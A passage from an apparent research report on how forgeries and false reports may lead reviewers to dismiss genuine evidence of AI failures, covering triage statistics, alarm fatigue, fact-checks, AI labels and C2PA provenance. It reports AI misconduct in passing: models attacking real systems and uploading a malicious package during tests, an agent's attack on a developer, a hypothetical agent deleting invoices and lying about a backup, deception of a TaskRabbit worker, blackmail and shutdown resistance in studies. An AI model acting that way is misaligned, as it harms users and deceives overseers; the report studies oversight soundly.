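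People also judged this case by what they had learned about Moltbook. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and cites Moltbook as a prime example of hype about agents. Shambaugh mentioned Li's research as a reason to consider whether a human was posing as the agent, though he wrongly described the result as a share of activity instead of a share of agents. This resembles Rini's prediction that doubt about one recording will spread to others. Some extra doubt was reasonable here because both cases involved OpenClaw agents whose owners could intervene unseen. Such doubt would be harder to justify about a fully logged laboratory test.

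Ars Technica, a technology site, then gave people a worse reason for doubt on 13 February by publishing an article about the attack with invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh. Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot had made them up when it couldn't read his blog, which blocks AI tools. The site retracted the article and confirmed in its *Editor's Note* (2026) that an AI tool had generated the quotations. It also dismissed a reporter, according to the OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), whose summary is labelled as AI-generated.

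Shambaugh feared that readers would take the retraction to mean that the story of the attack was false, and wrote that some already had. He asked Ars Technica to restore the original text and say exactly why it had retracted the article. Anyone who heard only that a news site had withdrawn its report could understandably doubt the attack, but the invented quotations had no bearing on whether it took place.

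### When false reports use up reviewers' time

False reports can do harm even if reviewers judge every one correctly, because checking them takes time. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, began paying for reports of security flaws in April 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, lead developer Stenberg (2026) announced on 26 January that the payments would stop at the end of that month. The scheme had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. But Stenberg told a Swedish news site, in remarks quoted by the blogger Tsai, that "AI slop and bad reports in general" had increased and that the project had to slow the flow of reports "in order not to drown".

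These reports concerned flaws in curl rather than failures of AI systems, so the case is only an analogy. It doesn't show that reviewers disbelieved genuine evidence. The project stopped rewarding people for reports but continued to accept them. Its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, said that bounties gave people too strong an incentive to "make up" problems in bad faith, and that the project still valued valid reports. Stenberg made his announcement before the payments ended, so it can't show whether the reports improved afterward.

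The curl developers can run the program to see whether a reported flaw exists. A chatbot's alarming answer may be harder to confirm, because the same question can produce a different answer the next time, and its developer may have changed the model since. A similar flood of false reports about AI systems could therefore take longer to sort, and hurried reviewers might reject more of the genuine ones.

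### Failures that a developer documents itself

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

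Anthropic's evidence of the attacks is much harder to dismiss than a stranger's screenshot. The company had transcripts of what its models did, published one of them, and told everyone affected, who could then check their own records for traces of the attacks. Anthropic also had little to gain from inventing an embarrassing incident, so its report is strong evidence that one took place.

A company's admission is better evidence of what it reports than of what it leaves out. Anthropic searched its own transcripts, and outsiders can't confirm that it found every incident. They also have to rely mostly on the company's judgement that the misbehaviour was narrow. Anthropic says, for example, that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. Researchers can test such claims only against the published transcript, which covers part of what happened.

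Anthropic's researchers also edited the transcript to see whether Mythos 5 would still attack when given clearer signs that the situation was real, and it did. This is a legitimate experiment, but if an edited transcript circulated without a label, people could mistake it for a record of a real incident. Someone who later learned of the editing might then doubt the original.

Better monitoring could produce more of this kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that looks for signs that a model is trying to break out of a test or has unexpectedly gained internet access. The system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. These alerts could help investigators find the relevant logs, though the developer would still decide who sees them.

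### Doubts that don't depend on forgery

People can discount evidence of an AI failure because they suspect someone fabricated it, because they think the test was contrived or someone wanted publicity, or for political reasons. Only the suspicion of fabrication is the harm discussed in this report, in which synthetic media lead people to disbelieve genuine evidence. The other doubts may or may not be justified, but they could exist even if nobody could fake a transcript.

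Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that many tests are contrived. They compare research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers were excited when a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically recorded sessions with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him. Summerfield and colleagues argue that AI researchers similarly rely too much on striking anecdotes, often work without proper comparison groups, and describe models as if they had human intentions.

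Summerfield and colleagues question what some reported AI failures show about how models would behave in ordinary use, but they don't claim that anyone forged the results. One of their examples is the well-known story that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA. They point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and used the website on the model's behalf. In another experiment, a model blackmailed a fictional employee, but the researchers had written the scenario to exclude other ways of reaching the model's goal.

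They also propose a comparison that could test part of their criticism. Some studies give a model conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task no matter what and to shut itself down, and treat its inconsistent behaviour as resistance to shutdown. Researchers could give it an equally contradictory but harmless task, such as recommending one dessert after learning that another is better. If the model were just as inconsistent, the shutdown result would be less alarming. Proving that the shutdown transcript was authentic wouldn't resolve this objection.

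One response is to look for failures outside the laboratory. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild* proposes monitoring the ordinary use of AI models, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected posts from X partly because of criticisms like these. Another response is to defend staged tests for a limited purpose, as Anthropic does when it argues that its case studies turn abstract worries into concrete failures that developers can measure. Looking outside the laboratory, however, makes forgery a bigger problem. A screenshot on X may show a natural situation, but anyone could have made it, whereas a laboratory can keep complete logs of the artificial situations it sets up.

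Suspicions of publicity-seeking are harder to classify. Critics who think a company publicised a genuine transcript to make its product seem powerful are questioning its motives, while those who think someone staged the behaviour for attention are questioning the evidence itself. Shambaugh considered whether MJ Rathbun's owner had staged the agent's behaviour, since there was a lot of excitement about OpenClaw at the time. Someone also launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within an hour or two of the story going viral, though Shambaugh thought this was probably the work of unrelated opportunists.

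Political dismissal means rejecting evidence because of the policies it might support. A legislator who opposes AI regulation could call a documented failure an excuse for new rules without disputing that it happened. If the legislator instead called the logs of the failure fake, knowing they were genuine, that would be a false claim of fabrication with a political motive, and the developer could benefit from the resulting liar's dividend.

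Nobody seems to have measured how often AI evaluators, meaning people who test AI systems or judge reports about them, reject genuine evidence as fabricated. None of the cases here shows a developer calling genuine evidence of an AI failure fake. The idea that evaluators will become too suspicious is therefore an inference from research on politicians, news and images.

To test whether evaluators are too suspicious of genuine transcripts, researchers could show them a mixture of genuine and forged ones that describe similar failures. They would need to ask separately whether each transcript was authentic and whether the behaviour was worrying, because an evaluator may accept that a transcript is real and still think the test was contrived. The answers about authenticity could be used to calculate d', which measures how well evaluators distinguish genuine transcripts from forged ones, and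 c, which measures their bias towards one answer. To tell excessive suspicion from justified caution, researchers would also need to know how often evaluators receive forged transcripts in their normal work.

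## What discounting would do to oversight

We can work out what would follow if evaluators more often rejected genuine evidence of AI failures as fake, even without a measure of how often they do so now. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring an AI system and intervening when there is a risk to reduce, and judges it by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, disbelief matters only if it prevents or delays an intervention, so a reviewer who doubts a transcript but still checks the logs does no damage.

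### Five stages between a failure and a fix

Suppose an accountant asks an AI agent to tidy her company's files. The agent deletes several hundred invoices and tells her, falsely, that it has backed them up. She saves the transcript and reports the incident. For her report to lead to a fix, someone has to notice it, believe it at triage (a quick first look to decide which reports get more attention), investigate it and act on the result. If the developer is reluctant, the public may also have to press for a fix.

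Reports of AI flaws already get lost before anyone can doubt them. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting these flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and only 3 of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Some people post flaws on social media instead, where they compete with hoaxes. Disbelief could add to these losses if the accountant keeps the transcript to herself because she expects nobody to believe her. This is an inference, since nobody has counted the reports people never made.

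At triage, a reviewer may have little besides the report itself. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version, how the user reached it and where the user was. Most of the reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave such details to free text, so an honest report can contain as little detail as an invented one. Bugcrowd, which runs schemes that pay people to find security flaws, describes AI-generated submissions with "little to no reproduction steps". In *Navigating the AI Wave*, its competitor HackerOne expects every report to include such steps. An accountant reporting a problem with an AI model probably couldn't write them. Reviewers who have seen many bad submissions may take her missing details as a sign of fabrication, but nobody has tested this with reports about AI.

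Investigators can compare the transcript with the developer's logs or try to make the agent repeat its mistake, so their first impression should matter less, though it can still affect how long they keep looking. Investigators at other companies may never hear of the problem. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw.

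Gaube and colleagues point out that people can intervene only if they understand what is wrong and have the power to change it. The investigators may have to convince a manager who would lose money by withdrawing the agent, and any remaining doubt about the transcript gives that manager a respectable reason to wait. This step is also an inference.

Public pressure matters most when the developer doesn't want to act or a government is undecided. It can also help much earlier, as when a widely shared post makes a company look again at a report it had dismissed. The experiments on politicians' false denials measured something close to public pressure, but nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with an AI company.

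### A worked example of triage

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to describe how overseers detect an AI system's inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory can also describe how reviewers detect genuine reports. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 reports a month, of which 20 are genuine, and their ability to tell genuine reports from fake ones, measured as d', is 1.5. The table shows how many reports they accept for investigation as they become more inclined to judge reports fake.

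| Response bias (c) | Genuine reports accepted, out of 20 | False reports accepted, out of 980 | Share of accepted reports that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 222 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 104 | 10% |
| 1 | 8 | 39 | 17% |

Raising c from 0 to 1 spares the investigators about 183 false reports but loses about 7 genuine ones. The trade-off worsens as c rises, from about 34 false reports avoided for each genuine one lost between c = 0 and c = 0.5 to about 16 between c = 0.5 and c = 1.

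The best cut-off depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. With 49 false reports for every genuine one, c = 1 is best if missing a genuine report does about 11 times as much harm as investigating a false one, and c = 0 is best if it does 49 times as much. The reviewers' employer pays for wasted investigations, while much of the harm from a missed failure may fall on users and bystanders. An organisation that counts only the harm to itself will therefore be stricter than safety requires, even if its reviewers know exactly how common fakes are.

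A surge in fake reports adds to this pressure. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, and most were false or poor. Suppose a similar surge brought 3,980 false reports along with the 20 genuine ones, and the team could still investigate only about 115, the number it accepted at c = 0.5. It would have to raise c to about 1.2, and would then accept 7 genuine reports instead of 12. Raising c would be sensible, and the reviewers would be as discerning as before, but five more genuine failures would go uninvestigated.

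The extra doubt matches a real increase in fakes, so this loss isn't generalized disbelief. It would become that if the reviewers stayed at 1.2 after the flood had ended, since they would then reject five genuine reports they had time to investigate. Floods can end quickly. At curl, the share of reports that proved to be real vulnerabilities fell from over 15% to below 5% in 2025, according to Computer Weekly, but it was back to 15% or 16% by April 2026, as Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

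### How small losses compound

If three stages each let through 80% of the genuine reports that reach them, 51% get through all three. If each lets through 60%, which is what the reviewers in the example accept at c = 0.5, only 22% get through. Lowering the rate at each stage by 20 percentage points cuts the number of genuine reports that get through all three by more than half.

The calculation assumes that passing one stage doesn't change a report's chance of passing the next. In practice, a report with a link to the saved conversation would probably do well at every stage, and a lone screenshot would do badly. If every report that passed the first stage also passed the other two, 60% would get through instead of 22%. The real figure is probably between the two.

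Reviewers may also learn of a failure after one report of it is lost, because other people may report it too. If three people report the same fault independently and each report has a 22% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is about 52%. This gives common faults some protection, unless reviewers take three similar reports for a copied hoax, but it doesn't help with a failure that happens once, in one company's files.

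### What people do after many false alarms

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments on how people respond to alarms that are often wrong. In a simulated chemical plant, 256 students did mental arithmetic while an alarm system flagged containers that might hold a faulty product. Depending on the group, between 10% and 90% of the alarms were correct.

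In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. Of the 35 people for whom at least half of the alarms were false, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms. This was a reasonable choice when most alarms were false, because participants lost the same number of points for ignoring a true alarm as for responding to a false one.

In the second experiment, participants could inspect a container before deciding. Each check took about eight seconds and interrupted the arithmetic. Participants now ignored very few alarms, and they checked most of them even when 90% were false. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference. But when the researchers gave participants another task, 3 of the 12 people with the least reliable alarms ignored more than 90% of them.

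An evaluator with access to logs is like the participants who could check, while someone looking at a screenshot on social media is more like those who couldn't. This suggests that evaluators will resist the effects of false reports better than the public, provided they aren't overloaded. But the comparison probably overstates their advantage, because the laboratory check was quick and always gave the right answer.

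Field studies of tornado warnings have produced mixed results. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues report in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that 74% of American tornado warnings over a five-year period were false alarms. They surveyed people within a month of severe storms and found that those in counties with a higher share of false alarms were less likely to take protective action. Yet respondents didn't seem to know how common false alarms were. About 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false.

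*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that when an area's share of tornado warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether they took protective action. All three studies compare places that may differ in other ways, so they are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the laboratory experiments.

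Air traffic controllers seem to cope well with false alarms. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) reports on 497 alerts that aircraft might come too close, 47% of them false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to miss them. They often acted before the alert sounded, which suggests that they were already watching the traffic.

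Intensive care nurses can also check an alarm by looking at the patient, but they hear far more of them. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* gives a figure of about 820 alarms per patient per day, more than 80% of which require no action. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* tested a manual meant to improve nurses' responses, 61% of which were ineffective before its introduction and 53% afterwards. A response was ineffective if the nurse silenced the alarm, delayed responding to it or ignored it without investigating the cause. Some of those alarms may have needed no response, but the figures fit the last of the plant experiments, in which extra work made people ignore alarms they could have checked.

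### When genuine failures are rare

Reviewers may also miss genuine reports because they see so few of them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared how people searched for a target, such as a weapon in a bag or a tumour in a scan, when it was present in about half of cases and when it was present in at most 30%. When targets were rarer, people were much more inclined to answer that there was no target, by 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to distinguish cases with a target from cases without one did not reliably change.

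Caruso and colleagues cite studies in which rarity alone raised the share of missed targets from 10% to 30–40%. They found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that journals' preference for striking results has inflated the average.

For reviewers of AI failures, the same shift would raise c and leave d' unchanged. Some of that rise would be justified, but it would still be a safety problem if the few genuine reports described serious failures.

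The shift was larger when researchers told participants after every answer whether they were right. Most of this feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Without feedback, the shift can disappear, and in some sorting tasks it reverses, as people start to include more doubtful cases in a category that has become rare. Reviewers of AI failures would probably get one-sided feedback, because investigations would reveal which accepted reports were false, but reviewers would seldom learn that a rejected report was genuine. This should make them stricter over time, though nobody has tested it.

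Wandering attention, rather than poor judgement, may explain the misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to it, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If the same is true of triage, a bored reviewer could overlook the accountant's report without ever thinking it was fake.

### Checking a report by running the test again

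Experts can sometimes avoid having to authenticate evidence of a failure by reproducing the failure themselves. This works well if the failure is frequent. But if it occurs once in 1,000 runs, 100 attempts have only about a 10% chance of producing it, and an investigator needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. An investigator who initially thinks a report is 50% likely to be genuine, and cannot reproduce the failure in 100 attempts, should still think the report is about 48% likely to be genuine.

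The accountant's agent also used particular files and software, which an outside investigator may not be able to recreate. Logs avoid this problem, but the developer usually controls them. Replication is therefore a good way to address doubts about a published laboratory test, but a much weaker way to address doubts about a single failure in ordinary use.

Members of the public can rarely check logs or repeat a test properly, but they can wait for a source they trust. If fakes make trust scarce, good sources may become more valuable, as the newspaper experiment in Germany suggests. An independent testing organisation with a good record, and the reports it publishes, might gain influence in the same way.

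This would help the accountant less, because nobody has heard of her. The developer is the organisation best able to confirm her story, so people who look for an authoritative source may end up relying on the company she is accusing.

### What a developer gains by denying a failure

Developers often decide which reports about their own AI systems to believe. Four of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined belonged to Anthropic, Google or OpenAI and accepted reports only about that company's products. The company with the most to lose from a genuine report may therefore be the first to judge it.

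Suppose a developer saves G if its false denial succeeds and loses P if someone exposes the lie. On average, it gains from lying only if the chance of exposure is below G / (G + P). If P is nine times G, the chance has to be below 10%. It may well be that low when the evidence is a screenshot that only the developer can check, but not when it is a test that outsiders can repeat.

The calculation leaves out denials that convince no one, although nobody exposes them as false. If doubt about transcripts were widespread, fewer denials would fail in this way, so lying would be more attractive. A developer may not have to lie, since it can truthfully say that it could not reproduce an answer, as Google did with some AI Overviews.

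Most evidence of AI failures is text, and politicians in the experiments gained most by denying text evidence. But the comparison is imperfect, because the participants read accounts of what a politician had said, whereas a transcript is supposed to be the record itself. The politicians also gained no clear advantage by claiming misinformation instead of simply denying the account. Companies could always deny their failures, so fear of fakes may give them little extra advantage.

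### When more doubt would help

Some extra doubt would improve oversight. It was mostly the right response to the viral stories from Moltbook, and it saves the stricter reviewers in the triage example a lot of time. Believing false reports is harmful too. A developer might withdraw a useful system because of a forged transcript, or engineers might spend a week on a hoax instead of on real faults.

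Believing alarming evidence too readily may also make people more likely to dismiss genuine evidence later. The plant experiments suggest that people who get many false alarms and can't check them will start to ignore true ones. AI safety advocates who share every alarming screenshot could therefore make the public more likely to dismiss the next genuine one, although the results on tornado warnings are mixed, so it is hard to say how strong this effect would be.

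But a stricter cut-off filters out genuine reports as well as hoaxes. When the reviewers in the example move from c = 0 to c = 0.5, they accept half as many false reports but also lose three or four genuine ones. If their d' rose from 1.5 to 2.0 instead, they could reduce the false reports they accept to the same number, 104, and still accept 15 genuine ones, as they did at c = 0. Whether doubt helps oversight therefore depends on whether it leads reviewers to look for better evidence or only to reject more reports.

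### A study that could test the argument

To test the full argument, researchers would have to find out both whether evaluators can recognise forged transcripts and whether suspicion changes what happens to genuine reports. With an organisation's consent, they could plant genuine reports of known failures, alongside forged ones, in its reviewers' queues. For an initial period, some reviewers would receive many forgeries and others few. After that, all reviewers would receive the same mixture, with few forgeries.

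The main result would be the share of genuine reports each group accepted in this final period. If reviewers who had seen many forgeries still accepted fewer, their doubt would be excessive, because both groups would by then face the same share of fakes. Researchers could also give a random half of the reviewers access to logs, which should reduce the difference between the groups if the plant experiments are a good guide. If the groups accepted equal shares even without logs, that would count against the argument.

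A second experiment could show the same genuine reports to members of the public, followed by silence from the developer, a plain denial, or a claim that someone forged the transcript. Participants would say whether they thought the transcript was authentic and whether they wanted the developer to act. To show that fear of fakes gives developers an extra advantage, the forgery claim would have to reduce belief in the transcript or demand for action more than a plain denial does.

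To have a good chance of detecting a drop in acceptance from 77% to 60%, the study of reviewers would need roughly 120 genuine reports in each group, even if every judgement were independent. If only 20 reports in 1,000 were genuine, each group would need about 6,000 reports in total. Planting a higher share of genuine reports would save time but could change the reviewers' behaviour. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment in which bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people better at finding rare targets but also led to more false alarms. Volunteers in a laboratory would be easier to study, but they would not have a backlog to clear or an employer with a product to protect.

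## Ways of keeping genuine evidence believable

A remedy for disbelief should make people more likely to believe genuine items but no more likely to believe fakes. In signal detection terms, it should raise discernment (d') rather than only shift the threshold for belief.

### Fact-checks that confirm a genuine item

A fact-checker who confirms a recording gives people a reason to believe that particular recording, so a correct confirmation shouldn't make fakes more believable. Schiff and colleagues tested a fact-check in their second study, which had 2,518 participants in spring 2021. Everyone read about a real scandal. Some saw no reply from the politician, some saw a reply that stressed uncertainty, and others saw that reply followed by a fact-check that found evidence the politician had made the remarks.

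The reply alone raised support for the politician by 0.08 standard deviations. When the fact-check followed it, support was 0.01 standard deviations lower than when the politician stayed silent. The fact-check seems to have cancelled the liar's dividend, but that dividend was small and not statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the fact-check's own effect could be anywhere between almost nothing and 0.18 standard deviations.

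The fact-check also went unanswered, though a real politician might respond to one. Everyone in that group saw the fact-check, whereas people outside a survey usually have to look for one. When the researchers offered participants more information on spotting fake news and deepfakes, fewer than 2% clicked on it.

The benefit may not last either. *Correcting campaign misinformation* (2024) tested how 1,841 people responded to a fact-check of a claim from Britain's 2017 election that EU immigration hurt the National Health Service. People corrected their beliefs, but the effect had disappeared by the follow-up survey. Because this fact-check debunked a claim, it is only a rough guide to how long the effect of confirming that evidence is genuine would last.

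Nobody seems to have tested whether confirming that a video is genuine helps after a politician falsely calls it a deepfake. Grohmann and colleagues found a large difference between the effects of that lie and those of an apology, but their study had no group that saw a fact-check.

Fact-checkers may also struggle to confirm that evidence is genuine. In July 2026 a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support went viral, and detection tools eventually identified it by an invisible watermark. His office then released a genuine photograph. Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026) describe in *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* how some tools found no trace of AI in the genuine photograph and others reported a low probability of it, but none could prove the photograph genuine. Journalists at a workshop they helped to organise in June said that a 70% confidence rating is of little use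 to a reporter, who has to decide whether to publish.

### Training people to tell the difference

Training can make people more discerning, more suspicious, or both. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) compared five short lessons in an experiment with 1,200 Americans, 1,112 of whom were included in the analysis. Afterwards, each person judged 5 real images and 10 fakes.

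Only two of the lessons clearly helped people detect fakes. One gave written tips on common errors, such as merged fingers and impossible shadows, and the other added an example image to each tip. A game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how image generators work had no significant effect. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the group averages.

| Group | Real images recognised | Fakes recognised | d' | c |
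|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 84% | 61% | 1.28 | −0.35 |
| Written tips | 83% | 69% | 1.44 | −0.23 |
| Tips with example images | 80% | 74% | 1.49 | −0.09 |

The illustrated tips made people better at telling genuine images from fakes, but also more inclined to answer "fake". In a feed of 1,000 images, 950 of them genuine, someone with the last group's scores would catch six or seven more fakes than an untrained person, but would also reject about 38 more genuine images.

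The four-point loss on real images could be chance, because the confidence interval runs from a loss of 9.2 points to a gain of 1.3. The paper concludes that the training did not increase scepticism towards real images, but its test of that claim was inconclusive. Two weeks later, neither lesson had a significant effect on how well participants detected fakes.

Other training has had a clearer drawback. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, which had 184 participants, those given a short training session were 2.8 percentage points more accurate overall than the control group, but the training seemed to make them worse at recognising real faces. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* that training in an experiment by Chen and colleagues improved the detection of synthetic faces by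 nearly 20 points but reduced accuracy on real ones by 5.

Kamali and colleagues got a better result with 32 US government intelligence analysts. In 2024 the analysts judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute lesson from an expert, and judged 40 more. Overall accuracy rose by 9 points from 72%, and the gains followed the pattern a good remedy should produce. Accuracy on real images rose by 14.2 points, which implies a gain of about 4 points on fakes, since the test had roughly equal numbers of each.

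The study was small, though, and the gain on real images could be anywhere from 0.7 to 27.7 points. Half the analysts saw one set of images before the lesson and the other half saw that set afterwards, so easier images can't explain the improvement. Practice might explain some of it, because every analyst had the lesson and there was no untrained group for comparison. However, the American experiment found no sign that people improve just by doing such a task.

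The expert warned the analysts not to rely on any single cue and prompted them to think about what made their judgements uncertain, which may be why they didn't simply become more suspicious. They could also look at each image for as long as they liked. A lesson based on the visible errors of image generators from 2024 will become less useful as those errors disappear, and people who still look for them may mistake an odd but genuine picture for a fake.

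### Telling people that most news is reliable

A reassuring message should move the cut-off the other way. It strictly fails the test, because it also raises belief in fakes. But in the first worked example, where 95% of the feed is genuine, a viewer who stopped leaning towards "fake" would accept about 27 more genuine items for each extra fake, so the message could still do more good than harm.

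In the closest experiment, Hoes and colleagues redesigned news coverage of misinformation to tell people that most of the public rarely encounters it. The redesigned coverage reduced belief in true claims about as much as ordinary coverage did. It was still about misinformation, so a message that never mentioned fakes might work better, but that message would have to be true of the material in question. Most news photographs are genuine, but the same may not be true of anonymous recordings that accuse a politician in the last week of a campaign.

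### Labels on AI content

Platforms can label synthetic material in the hope that people will trust the rest, and people do seem to respond that way. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises research on warning labels, which found that when only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, even after the labelling policy is explained to them. This makes genuine items more believable, along with any fakes that the platform missed.

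*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) measured the effect of AI labels on 1,354 people in the United States and the EU, who judged the claims in 24 social media posts. Each post paired a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated picture, with six posts for each combination. One group saw no labels, one saw a label on every AI picture, and one saw a third of the pictures wrongly labelled or wrongly left unlabelled.

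Labels made people less likely to believe false claims with AI pictures, as intended. But they also made people less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. They did not increase belief in true claims with human-made pictures. Overall, people became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, with d' falling from 0.47 to 0.41. They apparently took the label to mean that the claim was true or false, although it only described how the picture was made.

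The participants judged claims, so the experiment doesn't measure whether labels help people recognise a genuine recording. But its results suggest that labels are a poor way to restore belief in true posts. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), based on a representative sample of British adults, also found that people rated content as less accurate when it carried an AI label.

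A missing label is weak evidence that an item is genuine. LeeYouk cites an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues in which Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labelled only 61% of test uploads that carried standard signals of AI origin. The platforms labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified in a sample of high-risk content. If 5% of the items in a feed are deepfakes and the platform labels a third of them, the chance that an unlabelled item is genuine rises only from 95% to 96.6%.

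Platforms can also label genuine pictures by mistake. A focus group in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* worried that false labels on historic photographs could lead people to question the Holocaust or the attacks of 11 September 2001. Someone incriminated by a genuine video could point to such a label on it as proof that it is fake.

### How a provenance record works

A signature from a camera marks a file as genuine, unlike labels, which mark synthetic media. The main standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attaches a signed record called a manifest to a file. C2PA's members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

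When a C2PA camera takes a photograph, it computes a hash of the image, records details such as the time and the device, and signs both with a secret key. A certificate, much like the one behind a secure website, links the key to the camera's maker.

If a picture editor then crops the photograph in software that supports the standard, the program records the change and adds a new signature, so the file carries a history that begins with the original capture. An AI image generator can also attach a manifest stating that AI made the image.

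When the photograph reaches a reader, a checking tool recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. The two won't match if someone has changed the protected parts of the file without recording the change. The tool also verifies the signature and checks whether the certificate comes from an organisation on an approved list.

A successful check shows where the file came from, but the picture may still mislead. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a missile fragment outside a school in Israel. A signature could show that a camera took the picture, but reporters would still have to ask weapons experts whether the fragment came from an Iranian missile.

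### How provenance records fail

The simplest failure is that the record disappears. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove it, according to Darapaneni and colleagues. The file then looks the same as one that never had a record. Nothing about it suggests forgery, but an honest photographer can no longer use the record to show that the photo is genuine.

Stolen or misused keys are more dangerous, because they can make a fake look certified. Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that one of Adobe's checking tools still reported the signature as valid months later, while another approved tool reported it as invalid. Neither tool mentioned the revocation. The C2PA rules make checking for revoked certificates optional,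 partly to protect users' privacy.

Golaszewski and colleagues could also replace the timestamp on a signed image without the tools detecting the change. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves location data outside the protected part of the file, so they were able to insert a false location without invalidating the signature. They conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence.

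In another of their examples, a genuine image from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Expired certificates can cause this. Someone who wanted to dismiss the image could now truthfully say that it had failed an authenticity check.

Many honest people will make recordings without a signature. Freelancers, for example, may not own a camera that can sign them. WITNESS expects that a significant share of online content will never have traceable provenance. The signing model described earlier predicts that genuine recordings without signatures will lose credibility as signatures become normal.

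Some witnesses avoid signing because the record could identify them. WITNESS's *Reclaiming trust together* (2026) describes a report on how the certificates, metadata and identity details in these records could expose journalists and human rights defenders. Some news organisations deliberately give photographers in hostile places cameras without C2PA. Schellmann and Kshirsagar point out that the most dangerous reporting therefore "arrives looking the least verified".

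### Who uses these records, and whether readers care

Leica released the first consumer camera with C2PA in October 2023, and Adobe includes the standard in its Creative Cloud editing software. Companies that make image generators have adopted similar marks. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 attaches both a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark. But people can run downloadable models on their own computers, outside any company's control. The EU AI Act requires machine-readable marks on synthetic output. The Act's transparency rules are now in force, according to Mondaq's *When AI transparency tools might endanger human rights*.

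Provenance records are still usually lost between the camera and the reader. Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues describe a news organisation that has tried hard to use C2PA. The software that imported its photographs deleted the records until the organisation persuaded the supplier to fix it. In July 2026 its publishing system still didn't support the standard, so the records were lost at publication and readers couldn't check them. Another established news organisation declined to take part because it thought a second mark of trust might weaken its own brand.

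There is even less research on readers. LeeYouk showed 15 viewers posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran, with varying amounts of detail on how the creators had used AI. Viewers consulted these details, but approving of a creator's openness didn't consistently lead them to trust what the picture showed. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) calls for more research on how people respond to a mixture of files with and without provenance records. It is therefore unknown whether signatures, in everyday use, make people more likely to believe genuine pictures.

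### Evidence of AI failure

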